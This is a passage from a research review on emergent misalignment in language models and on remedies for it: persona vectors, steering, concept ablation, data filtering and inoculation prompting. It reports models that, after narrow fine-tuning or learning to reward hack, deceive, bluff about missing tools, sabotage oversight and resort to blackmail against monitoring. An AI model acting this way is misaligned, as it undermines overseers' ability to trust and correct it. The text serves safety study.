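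The latent did better as a detector, and the increase in its activation separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. Its activation also rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the models still gave no misaligned answers on the standard test. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. When Wang and colleagues ranked latents using the fine-tuning data instead of the test prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. An auditor who did not know what to look for could read a list of that length, though Wang and colleagues say they don't know how such an auditor would work out which latents cause harm.

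Other latents also contributed to the change. Steering GPT-4o with this latent made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make its answers less accurate, whereas steering with a sarcasm latent did reduce accuracy. Models trained on different sets of bad data also had different active latents and misbehaved in different ways.

Six months later, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the latents whose activation had fallen most. The one with the largest fall is normally active at the start of the assistant's replies. Restoring it alone brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, with incoherence also below 1%, and no other latent in this group worked as well. Many of the latents that repaired the misaligned models did little to make the original model misaligned when suppressed. Training on bad advice had therefore strengthened representations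 of bad characters and also weakened that of the usual assistant, a change that a search for increases alone would have missed.

### One direction across several models

Soligo, Turner and colleagues reached a similar result in open models with simpler tools that need no autoencoder. They computed a trait direction v from a misaligned model by taking its average activation over misaligned answers and subtracting its average over aligned ones. Adding v to the aligned model's activations made it misaligned. To remove misalignment, they ablated v, which means deleting the part of each activation h that lies along it. Ablation replaces h with h − (v̂·h)v̂, where v̂ is v scaled to length one. Steering subtracts the same amount everywhere, whereas ablation subtracts in proportion to how much of v the activation contains.

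Ablating the direction taken from one model made many different misaligned models better aligned, as Wang and colleagues summarise the result. Soligo and colleagues called the representation convergent because it was shared across models. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that directions extracted separately from models trained on different bad data mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8.

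Turner and colleagues showed how small an update could be and still cause the problem. Their smallest was a LoRA adapter of rank 1 on one weight matrix. At rank 1 the adapter's two thin matrices are a single column b and a single row a, so, apart from a fixed scaling factor, the output of the adapted matrix changes from Wx to

Wx + (a·x)b.

A rank-1 adapter computes one number from its input and adds a fixed direction to the output, scaled by that number. This is in effect steering, with a strength that depends on the text. Turner and colleagues also got a 14-billion-parameter model to give misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of its output stayed coherent, so the bad answers were not a by-product of a damaged model. But when Soligo and colleagues examined a model with several rank-1 adapters, different adapters appeared to specialise in different kinds of misalignment, so the update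 seemed to have several parts even in the setting most favourable to a single direction.

### The case for finding the direction and cancelling it

OpenAI's interpretation was that a model learns during pretraining to represent many kinds of people, including bad ones. Behaving like one of the bad ones makes a dataset of bad advice easier to predict, so training on that data strengthens a direction that already exists and brings out the character's other habits too. OpenAI was hopeful that developers might therefore be able to "detect misaligned activity patterns, and fix the problem before it spreads". For a continually trained model, this would mean that much of the value-relevant part of each update lies along a direction developers can identify in advance and cancel.

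The forum post *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* described retraining GPT-4o on the insecure code. It proposed a rival explanation, in which fine-tuning had broken the controls that post-training adds and the model fell back on its default behaviour. If so, a repair has to restore those controls, and there may be no malicious direction to cancel. The weakened assistant latent fits this account, as does Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that models that started out better aligned tended to deteriorate more.

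However, Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Training on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. The loss of safety training cannot explain that result, although fine-tuning could still have weakened this version's assistant-like manner. Each of the two explanations probably describes part of the change.

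### Restoring good behaviour with a few examples

A small amount of further training largely removed the misalignment. Wang and colleagues continued training the GPT-4o model that had learned from 6,000 answers containing insecure code, this time on secure code. After 30 steps, or 120 examples, its misalignment score had fallen to about zero. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked nearly as well, leaving a score of 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, every kind of bad behaviour declined, but some had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

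Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give a reason for caution about such small numbers. They alternated good and bad financial advice when training Qwen2.5-14B, and at first 40 good examples were enough to reduce misalignment sharply. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths. Their model and data differ from OpenAI's, so this doesn't overturn the GPT-4o result, but it does mean that a quick recovery can come from the style of the new answers and be weak evidence about the model's values.

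### What happened to the rest of the update

These experiments did not test the remedies on the problem that matters most in continual training, an update that causes unwanted change but also teaches something worth keeping. The narrow lesson was itself bad, so a method that erased all of it would still look successful. Schreiber and Goldstein note that OpenAI did not check task performance when it realigned its models. A result from Wang and colleagues suggests what such a check might have found. The model they realigned with secure code wrote less insecure code afterwards than the one they realigned with health advice. They suspected that the secure code had partly reversed the original training, while the health advice had mainly suppressed its spread to other behaviour.

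Nadaf's results cast more doubt on the hopeful interpretation. He extracted a small set of persona directions from Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training, then deleted them from the activations throughout fine-tuning. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero, while deleting the same number of random directions made no difference. But the model also did not learn the narrow behaviour in its training data. If that behaviour had been useful, the intervention would have failed the second test for removal, which requires the new skill to survive.

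Steering can also go wrong by changing a related value. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama-3.3-70B model whose rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7% after training on risky financial advice. Two methods of steering it with an honesty direction from the aligned model lowered the rate only to 24.2% and 20.8%. They also raised its score on an honesty benchmark from 46.2% to 79.4% and 74.6% respectively, far above the 56.3% it scored before that training.

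Some evidence suggests that a model can learn a skill and undergo a value change at different times. Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on insecure code, treated writing such code as the skill, and saved checkpoints every few steps. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, the last checkpoint before it became statistically detectable had on average 93% of the skill, and at least 90% in five of them.

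Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found less scope for learning the training data without becoming misaligned. In most of their runs, misalignment grew as the training loss fell, and changing the learning-rate schedule did not produce a clearly better-aligned model that had learned the data equally well. The two results are compatible if most of the misalignment develops in the last part of learning. A clean test result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because in OpenAI's experiments the toxic persona latent responded to amounts of bad data too small to affect the test.

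### Newer models and other kinds of data

The original insecure-code result is hard to reproduce in open models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but of 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both runs. Training on bad advice works better than training on insecure code at producing broad misalignment in small models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of answers to unrelated prompts were misaligned in three models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, respectively.

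Later work mostly supports the findings about persona latents. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the autoencoder comparison on four open models. Harmful training strengthened latents for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened latents for safety and the assistant's identity. Steering with a single latent could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or bring a misaligned model's rate of such answers close to its original level.

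The evidence for a convergent direction is weaker. Li and colleagues extracted directions from Olmo-3.1-32B after training on different datasets. The average cosine similarity was 0.77 between the medical and financial directions, close to the original finding, but −0.04 between the medical and insecure-code directions, which were therefore nearly orthogonal. Ablating the insecure-code direction in the model trained on bad medical advice increased its misalignment. A developer who reuses a direction from an earlier incident could therefore worsen misalignment in a later one.

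Format seems to explain much of this. The medical, financial and sports datasets that produced similar directions all consist of people asking for advice. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code with the same content, and turned insecure code into advice. Across the models and datasets they tried, using the code format lowered misalignment by about half. They also found that a fine-tuned model behaved worse on prompts whose activations in the original model were close to those of the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour. Prompting a model to play an evil character produced no such pattern. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a wholesale switch of persona. This is a fair objection to the strong version of OpenAI's account, but it is compatible with a weaker version, in which training strengthens a bad character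 mostly on inputs that resemble the training data.

### Misalignment from reward hacking

Few developers would knowingly train a model on bad medical advice, but they do use reinforcement learning on coding tasks. This training can teach a model to reward hack, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring without doing the task. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models that learned to reward hack went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals.

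Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They gave the model 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so a correct solution would fail, and hinted at ways to cheat, such as exiting the program before the tests ran. They then watched for misbehaviour elsewhere, such as using blackmail to stop a new monitoring system or inventing a violation to frame a colleague. Misalignment rose as the model began to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to cheat.

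Earlier in the year, OpenAI had examined the internals of reward-hacking models, and its findings complicate any plan to monitor a single direction. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of cheating on coding tests. The resulting model scored 0% on their main misalignment test, yet it became more likely to disable oversight, invent facts and answer confidently when a question required tools it did not have. The toxic persona latent's activation rose, though less than in the models trained on bad advice.

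Repeating the diff on this model revealed two other notable latents. One responds to characters deceiving each other, and steering with it made GPT-4o bluff more about missing tools. The other responds to descriptions of crimes, and steering with it increased sabotage of oversight the most. Steering with the toxic persona latent made the model sabotage oversight and invent facts more often, but not bluff more, so cancelling that direction would probably not have removed the bluffing.

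## Persona vectors and steering during training (July to September 2025, with later extensions)

OpenAI and Soligo et al. found their directions by studying models that had already become misaligned. In July 2025, Chen, Arditi et al. introduced persona vectors, which a developer can compute from the original model and a written description of the trait. A developer who expects an update to encourage sycophancy can therefore compute a sycophancy vector before training begins.

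### Extracting a persona vector

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, reran the recipe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. For the trait "evil", it goes as follows:

1. From a description of the trait, the researcher prepares five instructions that ask for it, a set of questions that give it a chance to appear, and a scoring rubric.
2. The model answers each question under two system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the conversation. One begins "You are an evil assistant" and continues with one of the five instructions. The other reads "You are a helpful assistant".
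3. A judge model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. The researcher keeps a pair of answers only if the first scores at least 50 and the second scores below 50.
4. For each answer x that remains, the researcher averages the activations at layer ℓ over the tokens of the response, leaving out the prompt. This gives h̄_ℓ(x).
5. The persona vector is the difference between the two group means:

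v_ℓ = mean of h̄_ℓ(x) over trait answers − mean of h̄_ℓ(x) over the other answers.

Step 3 is needed because models sometimes ignore the instruction, and those answers would weaken the contrast. Leaving out the prompt in step 4 keeps the instruction's tokens out of the average, although attention can still carry information from the instruction into the response. The vector also depends on the choice of contrast. Grant and colleagues used a neutral prompt, so their vector points from the ordinary assistant to the evil one. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues used a trait-suppressing prompt instead and also discarded incoherent answers.

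The recipe gives one vector per layer, and researchers usually choose among them with a sweep, steering with each vector at several strengths and scoring the results. The best layer varies with the trait and the model. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) followed earlier work in using layer 20 for sycophancy and layer 16 for hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B, and layer 16 for both in Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers to the 7B model's 28, they scaled the Qwen layer numbers up to 34 and 27 without a sweep, and they acknowledge that these may not be the best. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) report in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* that a full sweep takes about 10 GPU-hours per trait.

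### Traits the recipe misses

Zeng and colleagues applied the recipe to 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and steering added at most 10 points. A steerable trait scored below 70 and gained at least 10. The rest were intractable. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 natural and one intractable. In gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable, 29 natural and five intractable. The remaining trait was "evil", for which gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples that the recipe needs. (The same model also served as the judge, so it graded its own answers, though its scores followed similar trends to GPT-4.1-mini's in a check on three traits.)

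The original gpt-oss-20b did have a direction for "evil". Zeng and colleagues extracted a vector from a fine-tuned variant and used it to steer the original, which still refused in some of its written reasoning. Safety training can therefore prevent the recipe from finding a trait that the model still represents. This is a problem for monitoring values, because a well-trained model is most likely to refuse to demonstrate the most dangerous traits.

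Persona vectors seem to survive a lot of further training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted them from successive checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and found usable ones within the first 0.22% of pretraining. These early vectors still steered the finished assistant, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining. A developer may therefore not have to extract a new vector after every update. However, a vector that passes a steering test can still point in a mostly different direction from the one the model now uses.

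### Reading a trait and screening the training data

Researchers measure a trait by taking the dot product of a response's activation with the persona vector. Grant and colleagues trained models on evil or sycophantic answers, using various safeguards. After training, this measurement tracked how strongly the models expressed each trait.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues also used the vector to predict what a dataset would do before anyone trained on it. Suppose a training example has a prompt x and a target answer y. The original model writes its own answer y′ to the same prompt, and the projection difference is

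v·[h̄(x, y) − h̄(x, y′)].

A positive value means the target answer shows more of the trait than the model's own answer does, so training on it should raise the trait. Subtracting the model's own reading matters because training on an answer with a high reading has little effect on the trait if the model's own reading is just as high.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, connected this formula to influence functions, an older statistical tool that estimates how a behaviour φ would change if training gave one example z slightly more weight:

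I(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the weights, ∇φ is the gradient of the behaviour, and H describes how the loss curves around the trained model. Kowal and colleagues took φ to be the activation along a persona vector. Replacing H with the identity matrix and ignoring how the activations depend on the weights reduces the formula approximately to the projection difference. The vector filter needs even less computation because it drops the model's own answer and uses only v·h̄(x, y). On 1,000 examples, the full method took 1,170 seconds, the projection difference 142 and the vector filter 57.

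To compare these methods, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful, and then retrained it after removing the examples with the highest scores. The full method separated harmful from harmless examples best. The two that need less compute were competitive when the training data resembled the test questions, as with bad medical advice. They did much worse on wrong solutions to school maths problems, where the vector filter sometimes failed entirely. These methods work less well when the harm is least visible in the text, which is when a developer most needs them.

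A test on ordinary data was more encouraging. Kowal and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a public collection of human-written conversations, 2% to 3% of which are toxic. The model's instruction-following score rose from 38 to 67, and its evil score rose from about 0.5 to 2.3. When they trained on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter ranked safest, the instruction-following score was the same and the evil score was 0.8, so the increase in the evil score was about five-sixths smaller. However, the original increase was under two points on a 100-point scale, and part of the improvement may come from training on less data, since the evil score rose with the amount of data.

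### Tracing misalignment to individual examples

Kowal and colleagues also found that some harmful examples affect a model far more than others. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the data barely changed the rate. Removing the 20% with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the lowest-scoring 20% raised it to almost 55%. They trained 12 models for each condition, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run.

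Harmfulness is a poor guide to influence. When Paulo and colleagues chose the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text, the rate changed much less. In a dataset that was half good advice and half bad, WildGuard identified the bad advice almost perfectly. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, was 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for influence scores. Filtering by influence still worked at least as well. The most influential examples tended to be overconfident and plainly wrong, but these properties explained only part of the ranking.

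Training on only the 20% of examples with the lowest influence scores still produced a misaligned model, and it reduced the rate of narrow bad advice from about 95% to just under 80%. Part of the difference in broad misalignment therefore reflects how well the model learned to give bad advice.

Vetter and colleagues traced the persona latents to web documents about villains and domination in a collection of pretraining text. Fine-tuning on those documents did not cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did, so the format or phrasing seems to matter as well as the subject.

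A ranking made with one model is much less useful for another. Paulo and colleagues compared influence scores between models. The rank correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and some were negative for career and educational advice. Scores from two runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores usually worked, but less well than using OLMo's own.

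Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with a faster method in *Follow the Gradient*. They compress the gradient that each training example produces in the model's last four layers and compare it with the gradients of harmful answers. If the two align, training on the example pushes the weights the way that training on harmful answers would. They tested this on 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 of secure code. The harmful answers came from models trained on the insecure code, which gave them in response to questions unrelated to programming. The table gives the AUC for telling insecure code from secure code.

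| Model computing the gradients | Before insecure-code training | After, with its own harmful answers | After, with the other model's harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |

The left column is discouraging for prevention, because the link between the code and the harmful answers was weak or absent until a model was already misaligned. Transfer also worked in only one direction: when the Qwen model scored the code against Mistral's harmful answers, secure code received the more harmful score in about three-quarters of comparisons. A developer who filtered by those scores would have removed mostly the wrong examples.

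Training on ordinary instruction data can make a model easier to jailbreak, and the method transferred better on this less specific problem. Reddy and colleagues used a Qwen model with only 0.6 billion parameters to score 939,343 examples from Tulu 3, a public post-training dataset, against a set of unsafe responses, then removed the top-scoring 20%. Training on the remainder lowered the success rate of an automated jailbreak attack from 47.7% to 37% for a small Qwen model, from 38% to 30% for a Llama and from 48% to 41% for an OLMo. Scores on knowledge, coding and maths tests mostly stayed close to those of models trained on everything. Removing the 20% that a judge model rated least safe hardly helped. Some of the examples flagged using gradients looked innocuous, such as maths solutions containing Python error messages. Removing 40% of the data brought the attack's success rate against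 the Llama back up to 39%, so the cut-off needs testing.

### Adding the unwanted trait during training

Filtering is little help when the examples that shift the trait are also the ones that teach the skill. Preventative steering keeps all the data and changes the training instead. While the model trains, the researcher replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with

h + εv

at every token, where v is the persona vector of the unwanted trait and ε sets the strength. The model predicts the training answer from the shifted activations, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the error while v stays fixed. After training, the researcher stops adding v.

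Pushing a model towards hallucination during training is meant to prevent it from learning to hallucinate. The reasoning starts from the same idea as OpenAI's account of emergent misalignment, that training strengthens a trait when this makes the answers easier to predict. If the added vector already supplies the trait, training should change the weights less in that direction, and removing the vector afterwards should remove the trait.

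As a simplified example, suppose a model normally has a reading of 0 along v, and the training answers are easiest to predict at a reading of 3. Ordinary training changes the weights until the reading is 3. If the researcher adds 3 during training, the weights need not change along v, and the reading returns to 0 when the addition is removed. If the researcher adds 5, training changes the weights to offset the extra 2, and the finished model has a reading of −2, which means less of the trait than before training. Real training is messier, and Grant and colleagues found that at the strengths where steering is effective, the vector reverses the pressure along the trait direction instead of just relieving it.

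The protective effect depends on the direction of the added vector. Grant and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on intensely evil answers, which raised its evil score to 91.7. Adding the evil vector at layer 20 with ε = 2 during training lowered the final score to 33.3. A random vector of the same length left the score at 98% of its undefended value, and a sycophancy vector left it at 95%. On milder evil data, the evil vector reduced the score from 34.3 to 1.3.

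Tang and colleagues got weaker results when they steered a single layer in three models with ε = 3. Without steering, fine-tuning on trait data raised trait expression to between 89% and 100%. With preventative steering, trait expression ranged from 27.9% for sycophancy to 94.6% for hallucination, both in Llama-3.1-8B. The intervention also changed how often the models refused harmful requests. In follow-up experiments in September 2025, Chen and Arditi steered every layer, which may be one reason they report fuller suppression.

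Inference-time steering instead subtracts the vector whenever the finished model writes an answer. This can address a trait that a developer discovers only after training, but it also affects answers in which the trait was not a problem, and it must continue for as long as the model is in use. Preventative steering adds no computation when the model is used, but the developer has to identify the trait before training.

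### Learning new facts without more hallucination

Chen and Arditi compared the two methods on an update meant to teach Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct about events that happened after its training data ended. Unlike the updates in the emergent misalignment experiments, this one contained useful knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues had found that learning new facts makes a model hallucinate more, so Chen and Arditi tested whether steering could prevent the extra hallucination without losing the facts.

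They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to generate 1,000 facts about events after December 2023 and to phrase each as 20 different question-and-answer conversations, 20,000 in all. They tested each fact with a new phrasing. To measure hallucination, they sampled 10 answers to each of 20 questions and had GPT-4.1-mini score each one from 0 to 100. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to check for a broader loss of ability.

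Before training, the model answered about 6% of the questions on new facts correctly, because it could guess some of them from older knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 93% but also increased hallucination. Chen and Arditi then increased the strength of each steering method until the hallucination score was back at its original level of about 20. This took a coefficient of 1.25 for preventative steering and 2.0 for inference-time steering. Accuracy on the new facts was 79% with the first method and 37% with the second. As a share of the 87 points that ordinary training gained, that is

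- preventative steering: (79 − 6) / (93 − 6) ≈ 84%
- inference-time steering: (37 − 6) / (93 − 6) ≈ 36%

Inference-time steering also lowered MMLU accuracy substantially, while preventative steering largely preserved it.

This is good evidence that much of the rise in hallucination was separable from the facts. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether new facts cause hallucination by damaging old ones or by teaching a habit of bluffing. Adding a hallucination vector during training restored the hallucination score, and it is hard to see how that would protect stored facts from damage. This suggests that a change of habit played a part in this model, though the experiment was not designed to settle the question.

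The separation was still incomplete, since accuracy fell by 14 points, or roughly 140 of the 1,000 facts. The experiment covered only one model, and Chen and Arditi chose the steering strengths using the same hallucination score they reported. They checked the rest of the model's behaviour only with MMLU, and Tang and colleagues object that a capability test cannot show that the intervention leaves safety unchanged.

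### Using the method on harmless data

A developer who does not know which updates will cause unwanted changes might want to use preventative steering on all of them. Chen and Arditi tested how it affects updates that would not cause such changes. They trained the same Qwen model on medical answers containing mistakes, on correct medical answers, and on answers the model had written itself, which should hardly change it. Training on the correct answers or the model's own answers did not raise the evil, sycophancy or hallucination scores.

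With preventative steering, the evil score on the two harmless datasets stayed at about zero, and the sycophancy and hallucination scores fell to almost zero. MMLU accuracy barely changed.

Chen and Arditi concluded that the method is unlikely to harm performance on clean data, at least as measured by MMLU. But the update left the model with less of two traits than before, as in the simplified example where the vector adds more than the data calls for. Less hallucination is not always an improvement, because a model can also become overcautious, which MMLU might not reveal. In continual training, applying the method to every update as a precaution might push a trait further below its original level each time. The experiment covered only one round of training, so it did not test whether the effect would accumulate.

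### Steering towards a wanted behaviour in reinforcement learning

All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning. *VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used steering vectors in reinforcement learning, with the opposite aim of training a behaviour into the weights. Its method, Vector-Steered Policy Optimization, modifies GRPO, a common method that samples a group of answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. GRPO has trouble teaching a behaviour that the model almost never shows, because few of the sampled answers contain anything to reward.

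VSPO produces the missing answers by steering. A stronger model first rewrites 200 of the model's answers in two contrasting styles, such as expert and elementary, and the difference in activations gives the vector. During training, the model answers each question at several steering strengths β, for example −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. Each answer earns

reward = r₀ + αβ,

where r₀ scores correctness and α sets how much the behaviour counts. If a correct answer earns 1 and α is 1, a correct answer steered at 0.3 earns 1.3, a correct one steered at −0.3 earns 0.7, and a wrong one steered at 0.3 earns only 0.3. Training then makes the better answers more probable for the model without steering.

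That last step separates VSPO from preventative steering. Preventative steering applies the vector while the training error is calculated, so the vector can supply the trait and the weights don't have to change to produce it. VSPO uses the vector to help generate the answers but removes it when the model learns from them, so the weights have to reproduce its effect.

On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, VSPO raised the expertise score of Qwen3-4B's explanations from 26.3 to 64.3 and the model's accuracy from 44.0% to 75.4%. GRPO with an added reward for expertise reached only 30.6 for expertise and 63.5% for accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also trained the model to resist misleading statements from users, which is close to training against sycophancy. Its accuracy on questions containing such statements rose from 23.6% to 64.2%.

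Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of the vector. The behavioural part of the reward is the steering strength itself, with no check that the answer shows the intended behaviour. If a vector for expertise also made answers curt, VSPO would train the model to be curt as well.

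## Keeping a trait out by ablation, prompts and removable adapters (July 2025 to June 2026)

Preventative steering, introduced in July 2025, adds an unwanted trait to a model's activations during training so that the weights change less to produce it. That same month, Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which instead removes the trait from the activations. Later methods supplied the trait, as preventative steering does, first through a written instruction and then through a small set of extra weights that the developer discards after training.

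### Deleting a concept while the model trains

CAFT starts with a model diff, as Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inoculation Adapters*. The researcher fine-tunes a copy of the model normally and compares its activations with the original's. Candidate directions come from either sparse autoencoder latents or principal component analysis, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation in the differences. A person or a second model then reads the texts on which each candidate is most active and selects the candidates that represent the unwanted concept.

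The researcher then trains again from the original model. At the chosen layers, each activation h becomes

h − QQᵀh,

where the columns of Q are the selected directions, adjusted to have length one and be at right angles to each other. With a single direction, this is the ablation that Soligo and colleagues applied to finished models. In CAFT it stops when training ends.

The projection also changes what the model can learn. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the projected activation. The earlier layers receive g − QQᵀg, which has no component along the deleted directions, so training cannot reduce the loss by making those layers produce more of the concept at that point in the network.

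Casademunt and colleagues reported that CAFT cut misaligned answers about tenfold in models trained on insecure code, without making them worse at the task they were trained on. They also tried it on tasks where a misleading cue predicted the right answer in training just as well as the intended rule did. Deleting the cue's directions made the models more likely to learn the intended rule. Nadaf's similar experiment had also blocked the narrow behaviour, but he chose his directions before any harmful training, which may matter a great deal.

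It is not obvious why CAFT works, because zero is not a neutral value for an activation. If the original model's activations average −4 along the "evil" direction, setting them to zero has the same average effect as adding 4, which amounts to preventative steering. Chen, Arditi and colleagues suggested that this explained CAFT's success in their own tests on evil and sycophancy.

The CAFT researchers later tested the two effects separately in the Qwen model and the Mistral model they had used for emergent misalignment. Deleting the directions from the activations while letting the gradients through unchanged worked almost as well as full CAFT in one model, but did not reduce misalignment at all in the other. In that second model, deleting the directions only from the gradients recovered most of the benefit. The researchers could not explain why a different effect dominated in each model.

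The answer affects which directions a developer should choose. Blocking gradients helps only if training would have changed the blocked directions, which is why CAFT needs a trial run. Preventative steering may work with any vector that produces the same behaviour, even one that ordinary training would not have changed.

### Asking for the unwanted trait

In October 2025 two teams independently published a method that needs no access to a model's internals. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in separate papers both titled *Inoculation Prompting*, start with training pairs (x, y) of prompts and answers. They change each prompt x to x′ by adding an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then fine-tune the model on the pairs (x′, y), with the answers unchanged. They leave the instruction out when the model is used.

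Tan and colleagues first tested inoculation on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Ordinary training on this data teaches both habits. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B with an instruction to respond in Spanish and another with an instruction to use capitals, then asked both copies unrelated questions. The copy trained with the capitals instruction answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation at least 96% of the time. The copy trained with the Spanish instruction answered in all-capitals English only 35% of the time under a standard assistant prompt, but 75% of the time when the prompt also included an instruction to be concise. The method can therefore separate two habits that appear together in every training example, but how cleanly it does so depends on the habit and the test prompt.

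Training GPT-4.1 with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" sharply reduced the misaligned answers that emerged from training on insecure code, reward hacking, or eccentric tastes in art and music. The models still wrote insecure code without the instruction. Their scores on general knowledge and science tests did not differ significantly from those of models trained without inoculation.

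Wichers and colleagues tested four kinds of flawed training data:

- Coding answers that passed only the visible test. Trained on nothing else, Qwen 2 7B still wrote more correct programs than before training under two of the four inoculation prompts.
- Restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambiance went with a high rating. The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy that Llama 3 8B lost to this false pattern.
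- Maths conversations in which the user was always right. Most prompts asserting that the user was correct made Gemma 2B less likely to accept wrong answers later, usually at a small cost in accuracy on the same kind of problem.
- Persuasive but abusive replies from Reddit. Four of five prompts reduced harassment more than the alternative of training normally and adding a safety instruction afterwards.

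Both teams think the instruction works by making the trait less surprising. If the prompt already makes malicious answers likely, training has less to correct. Consistent with this, Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which brought out more of the trait before training usually suppressed it better afterwards, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases they examined. The fifth was Qwen 2, a base model that did not follow the instructions, so the team could not rank the prompts this way.

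Tan and colleagues found support for the same account in an experiment with an invented association. After they taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish, the prompt "You are Bob." inoculated it against Spanish about as well as a direct request did. A similar association between "Alice" and capital letters had a weaker effect.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can matter too. Calling the assistant "malicious" nearly eliminated emergent misalignment, while calling it "evil" reduced it much less. In the maths conversations, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Grant and colleagues found that the choice of which tokens count towards the training loss also affects how strongly a prompt suppresses other traits in the same data.

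The method has nevertheless reached commercial training. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, as cited by Riché and colleagues, reported that inoculation prompts reduced misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90% in production reinforcement learning.

### When the prompt becomes a trigger

Every inoculated example pairs the trait with a request for it, so a model can fit the data by learning to show the trait whenever the prompt contains a similar request. Tan and colleagues already found signs of this. Their inoculated models became misaligned again when told "You are evil", which might just be obedience. But "You write secure code", which doesn't ask for bad behavior, also brought back some misalignment.

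*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that this was a general problem. On three datasets, inoculation prevented misalignment on the standard questions, but the misalignment returned when the model was given the inoculation prompt, a harmless prompt of similar form, or even a prompt with the opposite meaning. Training on answers the model had written itself, or on answers that included written reasoning, weakened the effect but did not eliminate it.

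They also re-examined the educational control from the original insecure-code experiment. GPT-4.1 trained on the control's data was significantly misaligned when the test prompts mentioned an educational purpose, so the control had partly hidden the change.

Other remedies had the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4%, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when the test prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Training on up to 10,000 good examples after the insecure code did not remove this dependence on the prompt's format either. This weakens the evidence from Wang and colleagues that a few good examples can realign GPT-4o, because they did not test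 prompts with such cues.

A fixed prompt can also suppress traits the developer wanted. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even an arbitrary prompt, if it accompanies all the training data, can make whatever the model learns depend on that prompt. Some of inoculation's apparent success therefore comes from testing the model in a different context from the one it trained in. Varying the wording of the inoculation prompt restored the wanted trait, but also some of the unwanted one. Riché and Warncke could not determine how much of the effect came from this change in context, and the amount seemed to differ a lot between experiments.

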